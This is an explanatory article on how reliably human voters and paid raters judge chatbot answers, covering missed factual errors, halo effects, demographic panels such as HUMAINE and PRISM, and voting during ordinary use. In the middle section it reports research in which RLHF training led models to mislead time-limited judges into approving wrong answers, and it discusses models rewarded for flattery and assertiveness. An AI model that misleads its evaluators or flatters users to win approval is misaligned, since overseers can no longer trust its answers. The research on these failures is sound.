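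The workers looked for ten kinds of error. An answer could be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive or off topic. It could ignore the requested format, refuse a reasonable request, contradict itself, or claim opinions or abilities that a chatbot doesn't have. It could also misrepresent information in the prompt, which the researchers call inconsistency, or state something false, which they call a factuality error.

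As an attention check, some pairs included an answer to a different prompt. Workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and only 0.64 for factual errors. A refusal is easy to see, while checking a fact usually means looking it up.

Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall ratings. Refusals lowered them most, and factual errors and inconsistency much less. Four other kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, so the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect.

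The penalty for factual errors may have been small because raters overlooked the errors, or because they noticed them and cared more about other things. The workers who looked for errors may also have flagged the wrong answers, which would shrink the measured penalty even if raters cared a great deal about accuracy. The low agreement among these workers about facts suggests that this explains at least part of the result. Still, if raters miss or forgive errors, a model gains little in a ranking by being accurate.

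The attention checks also showed that people find it hard to judge one quality at a time. Putting an answer under the wrong question doesn't make its facts false, and workers were instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. But they still reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the misplaced answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of the whole answer, which then affects how they judge each part. So asking people to mark accuracy and style separately, as some evaluations do, doesn't guarantee that they judge the two independently.

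Workers who had looked for errors also gave overall ratings. For almost every kind of error, their ratings were more closely related to the errors they had marked than the other group's ratings were. The researchers conclude that looking for errors makes people give them more weight. That is plausible, but the same people marked the errors and gave the ratings, and someone who thinks they have found a mistake will naturally rate the answer lower. A fairer test would compare their ratings with errors that someone else had found.

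### Confident answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the answers. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions were to use either simple words or complex, technical language. Five models produced 1,500 answers, and a separate group of workers confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

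The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers contained. To estimate the true error rates, the three researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% of answers to 24%.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, workers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, workers | Inconsistency, researchers |
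|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Workers reported about one-eleventh as many factual errors as the researchers did in assertive answers, and more than half as many in cautious ones. Judging by the workers' marks, assertive answers were the most accurate of the three tones and cautious answers the least, the reverse of the order given by the researchers' marks. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors the workers reported.

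The overall undercount is better established than the differences between tones. The 300 answers were split among five instructions, about 60 each, so the researchers' own percentages have margins of error of around 10 points. The researchers also had expectations about the results, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. Even so, chance can't easily explain the difference between 4.3% and 20.3%.

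Part of the undercount arises because the study used the majority verdict of four workers, so one worker who found a mistake would usually be outvoted by three who didn't. If each worker had a 20% chance of spotting an error, the majority verdicts would show only about 10% of the errors, counting each tie as half an error.

The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers had little reason to be thorough. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, however long they took. Their median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes checking each pair for every kind of error.

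People also tended to give higher overall ratings to answers that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more confident. Llama 2, a model trained extensively on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers had similar ratings. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that such training makes models more assertive. The evidence is weak because the models differed in many other ways, and because two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which made the model they describe as the most "humble".

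An invented example shows how missed errors could reverse a ranking. Suppose model A is confident and wrong 10% of the time, while model B is cautious and wrong 5% of the time. Voters reject an answer when they notice an error in only that answer, and otherwise choose at random. If they noticed every error, A would win 47.5% of the votes and B would rank first. But if they notice 10% of A's errors and 60% of B's, they see an error in 1% of A's answers and 3% of B's. A then wins 51% of the votes, a lead as large as the one between the top two models on Arena's text ranking.

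### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li et al., 2024) analysed people's choices in real conversations with chatbots and also found that people were relatively insensitive to errors. They favoured answers that supported their own views and disliked it when a model admitted its limits. This dislike fits the low ratings that Hosking and colleagues' workers gave to cautious answers. But in real conversations, an answer that agrees with the user may also be more helpful, and one that admits its limits may contain less information.

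*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such preferences more directly by comparing answers with versions altered to have one fault. People chose the sycophantic version about 50% of the time, as they would if they had no preference. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The models also favoured vague answers and unnecessary jargon more than people did.

This suggests that people don't reward every kind of agreeable answer, but it doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because agreeing with someone's opinion about a tax policy is different from praising their question. The fault that OpenAI's users missed in GPT-4o may therefore have depended on the situation as well as the tone.

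### Known answers and a time limit

Preferences are hard to mark as right or wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) therefore asked people to judge whether answers were correct on tasks with a known solution.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each person saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Participants earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 otherwise. The correct answers came from an earlier group who had worked without a time limit.

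For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run it and write their own tests. When fully confident, they earned $9 for a correct judgement and $1 for a wrong one. Wen and colleagues had already tested a larger group of applicants for both tasks and rejected those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model.

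The judges saw answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. They did not know which version they were seeing. For the reading task, the researchers tried two sources of reward: judgements of similar reading answers, and votes from Arena.

| Task | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training | All judgements wrong, before training | All judgements wrong, after training |
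|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward based on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

(The approval figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The researchers counted a judge as approving an answer if they were more than 50% confident in it.)

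Error rates were already high before the training. The readers were selected, trained and paid extra for being right, yet they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. The programmers did better, but they still approved nearly three in ten wrong programs, even though they could run them.

After the training, judges approved many more wrong answers, while the models' accuracy hardly improved. The judges did not put in less effort. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

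Researchers disagree about how far ordinary training would have the same effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The automated judge that provided the reward did not see the passage. When they gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer model and made a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with human judges.

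Their criticism is a good reason not to assume that standard training would produce the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. But it doesn't invalidate the measurements of the judges. Capable people working under those time limits approved a large share of the wrong answers they were shown, and the figures from before RLHF don't depend on the disputed training stage. It is less clear how well either set of figures predicts arena votes, because arena voters choose between two answers instead of judging whether one is correct. They also have no deadline, but no bonus for being right either.

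### Ordinary voters and careful judges

Comparing ordinary voters with more careful judges shows how much less reliable votes are when people make them hastily. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement between two groups as the probability that two people, one chosen at random from each group, will give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 Arena battles from two model pairings, both involving GPT-4 Turbo, and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge them again. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked the facts with a search engine and spent an average of three to five minutes on each battle.

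| Measure | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, voters and first student | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Agreement, voters and second student | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Agreement between the two students | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, first student | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, second student | 86.9% | 89.4% |

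Chiang and colleagues say that voters agreed with the students 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the students agreed with each other, mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That is an average over two pairings, and the gap was much larger against Llama (14.5 points) than against GPT-3.5 (one point).

Both students, who checked the answers carefully, gave GPT-4 Turbo a higher win rate than the voters did against both Llama and GPT-3.5. Against Llama, the voters' win rate corresponds to a lead of about 254 points on the leaderboard scale, and the students' win rates to leads of about 329 and 370. The voters still picked the right winner, but by a smaller margin, and mixing in random votes would shrink the margin in the same way. Assuming the students' average is correct, the voters' results are what would happen if about 18% of the votes in the Llama pairing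 and 27% in the GPT-3.5 pairing were random.

That calculation is only a rough guide, because the sample is small and the two students disagreed about GPT-3.5. The students also judged answers to other people's prompts. A voter who asked for a short answer because they were busy might have had a good reason to prefer an answer that a student with a search engine rejected. Chiang and colleagues attribute most disagreements between the students to prompts without a single correct answer.

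*VisionArena* (2024) made a similar comparison for a voting site where people ask questions about images. Leaving out ties, users agreed with PhD students 72% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 77% of the time. Model scores based on the students' judgements of 516 battles had a correlation of 0.88 with the site's scores. Because the students were giving their own preferences, these results show that the two groups had similar tastes, but not that either group would have caught a false claim.

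Both studies come from people who run voting sites and want to show that their votes are good. The results are still reasonable evidence against the view that arena votes are mostly noise. They don't rule out mistakes that favour one kind of model, and the experiment with assertive answers gives a reason to expect such mistakes.

Voters and specialists differ more when judging an answer requires professional skill. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) asked experts and crowd workers to assess the same conversations. In 48% of the cases where the experts' median judgement was that a reply was dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. This measure may make crowd workers look worse than they are, because one unusual judgement is enough to count. But some crowd workers saw support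 in replies that experts found dismissive, so the groups differed in more than how strict they were.

### Effort, time and knowledge

People can miss an error because they didn't try to find it, ran out of time, or didn't know enough to recognise it. None of these experiments varied effort, time and knowledge separately, so we have to infer how much each contributed.

A voter lacks effort if they could have found an error but didn't look for it. Finding the cake-tin mistake in Surge's example took only a minute of arithmetic. Hosking and colleagues' workers passed the attention checks, so they read the answers, but they may not have looked up the facts. They earned a fixed fee for each pair, which rewarded speed, and no bonus for finding mistakes. Lack of effort therefore probably explains some of the errors they missed, although it is hard to separate unwillingness to check from the time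 pressure their pay created.

Lack of time best explains Wen and colleagues' reading results. Their passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, but the judges had only three minutes. The researchers chose skilled judges and paid them more for correct answers, so carelessness and poor English explain little of the failure. The people who set the correct answers had no time limit, which suggests that ordinary readers can solve these problems given enough time. Confirming that time was the cause would have required giving similar judges different amounts of it, which the researchers didn't do.

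More time doesn't help someone who lacks the knowledge to recognise a problem. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) studied how researchers assess AI answers to questions about scientific papers. One expert noticed that an answer treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible. Someone outside the field could reread that answer many times without noticing the error. Another expert tested whether the system had taken information from a paper's main text or its figures, then opened the paper to check whether the system had cited the right sections. Outsiders could use the same method, but only if someone told them that figures are a likely place for mistakes.

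Asking people whether they are experts isn't a reliable way to find those with this knowledge. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on sentences where "they" could refer to one person or several. Crowd workers who claimed expertise in English scored 68.5%, and those who didn't scored 69.0%. Local students scored 80.8%, even though English was their second language. The researchers suspect the recruitment site's question about English expertise didn't make clear that they wanted people who had studied linguistics. The students may also have tried harder, so knowledge alone may not explain their higher score.

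People can miss mistakes because they lack time, expertise or motivation, and these causes can combine. If a doctor and a lawyer each have one minute to judge a long answer about drug interactions, both may miss a dangerous mistake. With half an hour, the doctor might find it while the lawyer still doesn't. A bonus for accuracy would help the lawyer only if it led them to a reliable source. An evaluator who sees only their one-minute judgments can't tell which of them would benefit from more time.

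### Answers from newer models

The experiments that measured missed errors used models that are now old. Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023, Wen and colleagues trained two small seven-billion-parameter models, and the careful judges in Chiang and colleagues' study assessed GPT-4 Turbo and weaker models. A short search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that repeated these tests with current models.

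It isn't clear whether the problem has become better or worse since then. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes for voters to miss, but people also give them harder work, where finding a mistake, such as a faulty step in a long proof, may require specialist knowledge. The old percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how many errors people miss today, although voters' effort, time and knowledge are still limited.

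Related studies from 2025 and 2026 don't suggest that paid judges have become more consistent. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's ability to make their own decisions, 468 paid workers assessed 900 answers. The study included attention checks and asked workers to explain any problems they found. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, each worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320. The agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average was 0.583.

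When the researchers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the workers, they usually sided with o3. They suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or spent too little time, but they didn't test either explanation. They also had a reason to favour the language models, which their benchmark uses as judges. In any case, a model can match the average of several people and still be inaccurate if they all missed the same problem.

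*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in a text classification task. Language models agreed with the study's human coders more than crowd workers did. But the crowd workers disagreed more on texts that had divided the coders than on texts where the coders were unanimous. So some of their disagreement came from ambiguity in the texts, which more careful reading might not have removed.

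Newer chatbots have also made it easier for paid judges to avoid the work. Wen and colleagues rejected some applicants for submitting explanations that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, and they stopped judges from copying the programs out of the testing page. The text-sorting study disabled copying and pasting for the same reason. A worker who asks a chatbot to choose between two answers may pass an attention check and submit a convincing explanation, but the result will reflect the chatbot's preference. The language models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favored flattery much more than people did, and chatbots used this way may do the same.

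## Panels recruited to represent the public

HUMAINE, a study by Petrova and colleagues, used one of the largest panels recruited to compare chatbots, with 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. It found that age groups rank models differently. In June 2026 the researchers' employer, Prolific, reported that a person's age, country, education and ethnicity reveal almost nothing about how that person judges, which seems to contradict the earlier finding.

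### How HUMAINE collected its votes

Petrova and colleagues set recruitment targets for 22 groups, ten American and twelve British. In each country, three groups were age bands (18–34, 35–54, and 55 or over) and four were ethnic categories. The rest were political groups, three in the United States and five in Britain. The groups overlapped, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belonged to three of them and could take part once for each. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

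Participants chose a topic from their own lives, and the software sent each message they typed to both models. The median conversation had six turns, compared with an average of 1.3 in the early Arena data. A language model checked for low-effort input such as one-word messages, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. Participants then chose model A, model B or a tie on five questions. Four covered task performance, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted, and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth asked for an overall winner.

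Sending the same messages to both models keeps the comparison fair but makes the conversation less natural. If one model asks about a traveller's budget and the other lists ten hotels, the reply "£500" makes sense only as an answer to the first. The researchers also did not compare these votes with votes cast after a single turn. HUMAINE differs from Arena in its voters, its prompts and the length of its conversations, so comparing the two cannot show how much the extra turns improved the judgements.

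The panel's prompts differ from Arena's. A language model classified 71.5% of the panel's conversations as information seeking and only 2.4% as technical assistance. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, followed by sport at 8.8%. On Arena, about 30% of prompts concerned software or AI. The panel seems to have solved the problem of too many programmers, although people may ask a chatbot different things at home than in a paid study.

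### The ranking model, term by term

HUMAINE's ranking model adds ties and group differences to the Bradley–Terry model. For each question, every language model has a baseline score, θ. When someone compares models A and B, A's predicted advantage is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Here u_A is the sum of three adjustments to A's score, one each for the voter's age group, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The chances of each result are then

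P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators, so that the chances add up to 1. The term ν sets how common ties are, and each question has its own value. If ν is 0.22, two equal models tie 10% of the time, and if it is 3.7, they tie 65% of the time. An advantage of 0.2 gives A 60% of the decisive votes in both cases. But A wins 54% to 36% with the first value, and only 21% to 14% with the second.

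Each trait's adjustments add up to zero across its groups. Suppose A's baseline is 0.10 above B's, and A's age adjustments are +0.2 for the youngest band, 0 for the middle one and −0.2 for the oldest. If B has no adjustments and no other trait matters, A's advantage among the youngest voters is 0.10 + 0.2/√3, or about 0.22, and they prefer A 61% of the time. Among the oldest voters the advantage is about −0.02, so they narrowly prefer B.

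To produce one population-wide score, the researchers weight each group's adjustment by the group's share of the population. This applies post-stratification to the group adjustments instead of to individual votes. If 30% of adults are in the youngest band and 40% in the oldest, A's average age adjustment is 0.30 × 0.2 − 0.40 × 0.2, or −0.02, and its lead over B falls from 0.10 to about 0.09. The researchers describe all the weights as census data, but neither country's census records party support, so the political weights must come from another source.

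In a group with 2,000 comparisons, each of the 28 models appears only about 143 times, so a simple win rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Separate rankings for each group would therefore be very noisy. HUMAINE's ranking method starts by assuming that group differences are small and allows larger ones only where the votes support them. For age, the starting assumption is that an even matchup shifts to something like 53–47 within one age band. One parameter per trait controls the size of all the adjustments for that trait, so if age groups disagreed about only one model, the method would probably understate that disagreement.

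The model also adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics without allowing for the effects of particular combinations. Petrova and colleagues tested this using tie rates, and found that combinations of traits explained 7% to 50% of the variation between subgroups. The 50% came from Britain, where some subgroups were tiny, including one of 26 Black supporters of Reform UK, so some of it is probably due to chance. Tie rates also only measure how often people preferred one model to another, not which one they preferred, so the researchers still don't know whether adding up the effects works for preferences.

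A model's final score is its expected number of points from one comparison with each of the other 27 models, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. That probability accounts for chance in the votes but not for an unrepresentative panel. A version of DeepSeek's V3 came second. The next three models had closely overlapping intervals, and many lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart.

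### How much the groups disagreed

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second among the young and tenth among those 55 or over. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank improved with the age of the raters, and it ranked first among older people in both countries.

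Some of this movement must be chance, because near-tied models change places easily. Petrova and colleagues do not report how large a shift chance alone would produce. The order of the two smaller figures means little, since it is reversed in *HUMAINE* (2025), a post announcing the first results, which described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low. The post also said that group differences were not large enough to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking.

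In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) partly tested whether a ranking depends on which voters are asked. They had 3,234 people in Britain compare excerpts from political debates, and ranked the 22 debaters (13 humans and nine AI systems) by how persuasive people found them. They then ranked the debaters separately for each group of voters and counted how many of the 231 possible pairs changed order.

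| Group | People | Pairs in a different order from the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 1,591 | 3% |
| Right-leaning | 447 | 11% |
| Aged 18–30 | 774 | 4% |
| Aged 41–50 | 679 | 8% |
| Aged 61–70 | 265 | 10% |
| Over 70 | 58 | 22% |

Disagreement seems to grow with age, but it also grows as the groups get smaller. Small groups give noisier rankings, and large ones contribute more of the votes behind the overall ranking. Robinson and colleagues leave the age pattern for a larger study to test. HUMAINE's 22 groups were similar in size, so group size can't explain why age mattered more than ethnicity there. Still, noise in a table of group rankings can easily look like a difference in taste.

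### Five questions and one impression

HUMAINE's participants called ties much more often when judging the four separate qualities than when choosing an overall winner. The tie rate was 65% on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% for the overall winner. On task performance, ties rose from 32% in the youngest age group to 39% in the oldest.

A conversation about football gives little reason to call one model more ethical than another. *HUMAINE* suggests that the trust question often did not apply, but participants had no option to say so, and a tie could mean either "equally trustworthy" or "nothing to judge". Few people chose a winner, which made the ranking unstable. Grok 3 narrowly led on trust in the first results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the later paper.

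Ratings of the four qualities also overlap heavily. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (June 2026), based on 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes, reports that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in answers to the five questions. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the answers to any two questions. Prolific calls this a halo effect, meaning that an overall impression influences the judgement of each part.

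There are signs of a halo effect, though the correlation could also be real, since a model that reasons better may well explain itself better. Hosking and colleagues' workers reported more factual errors in an answer when it appeared under the wrong question. In HUMAINE's pilot study, 514 Americans rated conversations on 30 scales, which the researchers tried to group into five qualities. The ratings of task effectiveness and reasoning were too alike to separate, and the estimated correlation between them was 1.006, above the possible maximum of 1. The researchers therefore reduced the five qualities to four.

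The extra questions are still useful for some votes. Prolific found that in about 17% of decisive votes, people preferred the losing model on at least one quality, as when someone chose the friendlier model even though it had accomplished less. These people were slightly less keen to use the winner again (4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.52 when people preferred the winner on nearly every quality). Even so, an evaluator shouldn't treat the four answers as independent measurements.

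### The 66% limit

Prolific also tried to use the text of the conversations to predict which model each person would choose. It measured features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, and had a language model score the quality of the answers. The best methods were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing both answers to a language model and asking it to pick the winner changed the accuracy by only about one percentage point, even when the prompt included the same person's earlier reasoning. The statistical models of Compar:IA votes reached a similar limit of 64.2%.

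The match between Prolific's 66% and the 65% from the halo analysis is probably a coincidence, although Prolific thinks otherwise, because the two percentages measure different things. The 66% is a rate of correct predictions, and a method that explained none of the variation in people's choices would still be right half the time. The 65% describes how the five answers relate to one another, not how well they can be predicted from a conversation. A simpler explanation for the low 66% may be HUMAINE's pairing method, which favoured matchups with uncertain outcomes. If the 2026 data came from the same method, they contain an unusual number of close matchups.

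The remaining 34% could be stable taste that the software can't detect, or inconsistency. Suppose that on every pair, each voter has a 66% chance of choosing one answer and a 34% chance of choosing the other. No method could then predict more than 66% of the votes, and people who judged the same pair twice would repeat their choice only 55% of the time. People with fixed tastes would nearly always repeat it. Prolific plans to ask the same people to judge the same pairs again, but until it does, nobody knows how reliable a single HUMAINE vote is.

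There is some evidence of stable differences between people. In Prolific's data, a person's past votes helped predict whether they would call a tie, but not which model they would choose. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva (2026) predicted choices better on a different dataset by learning how much weight each person gave to subjective features of an answer. Prolific may have had too few votes per person to do the same, since only 2,386 of its 23,707 participants had made five or more comparisons.

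### How a 1% effect can reorder a ranking

Prolific claims that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, but the 1% in its detailed results refers to how engaged people were, measured by how much they wrote in optional comments. A separate test found almost no link between demographic groups and styles of judging, such as a tendency to favour one model on every quality. Neither result measures how well age predicts which model a person prefers.

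But even if demographics did explain only 1% of the variance in people's choices, the effect on a ranking could be large. Suppose half of all users are young and half are old. The young prefer model A to model B 55% of the time, and the old prefer it 45% of the time. The variance between the two groups is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the total variance of an evenly split vote is 0.25, so age explains 1% of it. Someone who knew a voter's age could predict their choice 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

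On the leaderboard scale, though, A is 35 points ahead among the young and 35 points behind among the old. Only 34 points separate first place from fifteenth on Arena's text ranking. If its rivals appealed equally to both age groups, a model tied with the leader overall could therefore rank first in one group and about fifteenth in the other. With 2,000 votes in each group, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, so the evaluator would easily detect the difference between the groups, even though it is barely noticeable in any one person.

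Prolific uses the same reasoning to explain why rankings differ between the United States and Britain. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three or four places higher in the United States, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three or four places higher in Britain. These averages are useful to a company choosing a model for a whole country, but they are almost no help in choosing one for a particular person.

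The finding is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for Prolific, which sells demographically balanced samples. But Prolific also has a new project to promote, which measures participants' psychology and attitudes to AI in the hope that these will explain what demographics don't.

### PRISM: longer sessions in more countries

Petrova and colleagues studied only two countries. An earlier study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), covered 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, recruited in late 2023. The sample included Americans and Britons matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Participants completed a survey about themselves and then held six conversations, two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. They earned £9 an hour, and sessions averaged 70 minutes.

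Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the rating as a number from 1 to 100 that participants did not see. Unlike a vote, a rating captures how much someone prefers an answer, although one person's 70 may be another's 85. The researchers told all 21 models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would have less influence on the ratings. As a result, the study could not show how the models handled requests that need long answers.

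The ranking depended on the topic of conversation as well as on who took part. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well on controversial topics and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Even a panel that matched the census would therefore give the wrong ranking for everyday use if its organisers asked only about controversial topics. Rankings also varied by region, with Mistral-7B rising seven places in Africa and a small Llama model falling seven in Asia. These regional shifts are less certain, because in random samples of 100 people, nearly all of the top ten models were about equally likely to rank first.

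Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a small group, found the model it rated highest, and measured how much the wider population liked that model. Groups of 10 picked poor models more often than groups of 100 did. All-male groups chose models that suited other Americans less well. All-white groups of 100 did slightly better for the American population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but left non-white people worse off.

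No model was most people's first choice. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being chosen over three others, where random choice would give 25%.

The participants in PRISM, HUMAINE and the study by Robinson and colleagues all came from Prolific, so all three panels consist of people who had signed up to do online research for money. Weighting for age, ethnicity and politics can't correct for other differences between these people and the general public, and HUMAINE did not balance its groups by education or income. Only 10% of PRISM's participants said they were unfamiliar with language models, even though ChatGPT was barely a year old. These panels are probably closer to the public than Arena's visitors are, but no one has checked their preferences against a random sample of the population.

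### Showdown: votes during ordinary use

Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, bases its Showdown ranking on votes from people who are using a chatbot for their own purposes, instead of recruiting the public or a panel. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes voters using an app that gives them access to many models. The app occasionally offers to compare the model they are using with an unnamed one, and they can decline before they see either answer. If they accept, they choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", and then continue their conversation.

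This reduces the problem of people inventing prompts for a study, and it gives voters a reason to choose well, since they will continue from the answer they choose. But letting people decline a comparison may create a new bias, because people in a hurry, such as someone rushing to finish an email, may decline more often than people with time to spare. Scale AI does not say how often people decline.

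People might also favour the model they had already chosen. Scale AI's ranking model includes a term for this, and *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect close to zero in a later version for spoken conversations. More than half of those comparisons came after the first turn, so votes during ordinary use can cover longer conversations without a required minimum length.

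SEAL Showdown's voters are contributors to Outlier, Scale AI's own platform, though *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) calls the rankings "representative". The voters are unpaid, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), and get free access to models that would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month. They aren't typical of the public. Their median age is 31, only 7.4% are 55 or over, and almost nine in ten have a college education or are getting one. A few regulars don't dominate the voting as they do on Arena, which is an advantage. Scale AI points out that people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3% of the total.

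The differences between groups that Gu reports may come from how Showdown assigns ranks. A model shares first place if no rival is clearly ahead of it, allowing for the confidence intervals. Small groups have wide intervals, so more models will share first place in those groups even if everyone has the same tastes. Gu says that Google's Gemini joined the leaders among people over 50 and in Africa and Oceania. These groups are small on Showdown. Africa supplies 8.6% of users and Oceania 2.1%. HUMAINE's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro does better among older people is stronger evidence of a real difference, because its age groups were much more equal in size.

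The reasoning version of GPT-5, which works through a problem before answering, did well on tests of ability but ranked 19th of 22 on Showdown at its default setting. In *SEAL Showdown*, a follow-up from November 2025, Scale AI also tested whether voting during ordinary use had caused the low rank, by asking annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with its rivals. GPT-5 still lost most of its decisive comparisons with 11 of 12 models, so the voting method was probably not the cause.

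Prolific likewise found that reasoning models ranked in the bottom half for preference, although a language model had given their answers top marks for helpfulness and completeness. On Showdown, extra reasoning helped Anthropic's Claude models on hard prompts, but such prompts were too rare to affect the ranking much. A ranking based on typical questions is therefore a poor guide for someone who needs help with unusually difficult ones.

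(Scale AI has a possible conflict of interest too. OODA Loop, a news site that carried part of Bloomberg's story, notes that Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the company. Showdown's first ranking did Meta no favours, since Llama 4 Maverick shared last place.)

### Substance, flattery and length

Prolific used HUMAINE's votes to test whether people prefer good answers or merely pleasing ones. A language model scored each conversation on features such as how far it achieved the user's goal and how much it flattered the user. Prolific then estimated how a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature changed a model's odds of winning the vote, after adjusting for the strength of the two models.

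| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Share of votes between equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves the user's goal | +28% | 56% |
| Flattery | +12% | 53% |
| Verbosity | −4% | 49% |

Flattery helped, but less than substance did. The figure for flattery was 33% before allowing for the models' strength, but Prolific attributes about 60% of that to differences between the models. People also slightly preferred overconfident answers to ones that expressed appropriate doubt, which fits Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where workers missed more errors in assertive answers.

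Prolific's headline figure is more favorable to voters. More effective answers that did not rely on length or flattery had 2.5 times as many wins as less effective answers that were longer or more flattering. But Prolific says that the gap between the two kinds of win narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026, while the share of contests decided on surface appeal rose from 6.6% towards 9%. If those contests are the second kind of win, the ratio has fallen from about 2.5 to about 1.7, and the two kinds together cover only about a quarter of the votes.

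All of this depends on a language model's scores, which may be too coarse to support precise conclusions. In the original HUMAINE data, 92.6% of conversations scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for achieving the user's goal. Prolific also used a language model to suggest features that would explain people's choices, then had it score conversations without showing it which model had won. Adding those scores made the predictions slightly worse. Prolific does not publish the conversations, so outside researchers can't rescore them.

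The result for length is the most surprising, because longer answers won more votes on both Arena and Compar:IA. The studies measured length in different ways:

| Data | Measure of length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2024 | Tokens | Longer answers won more often |
| Compar:IA | Tokens | Longer answers won more often, especially when answers were short |
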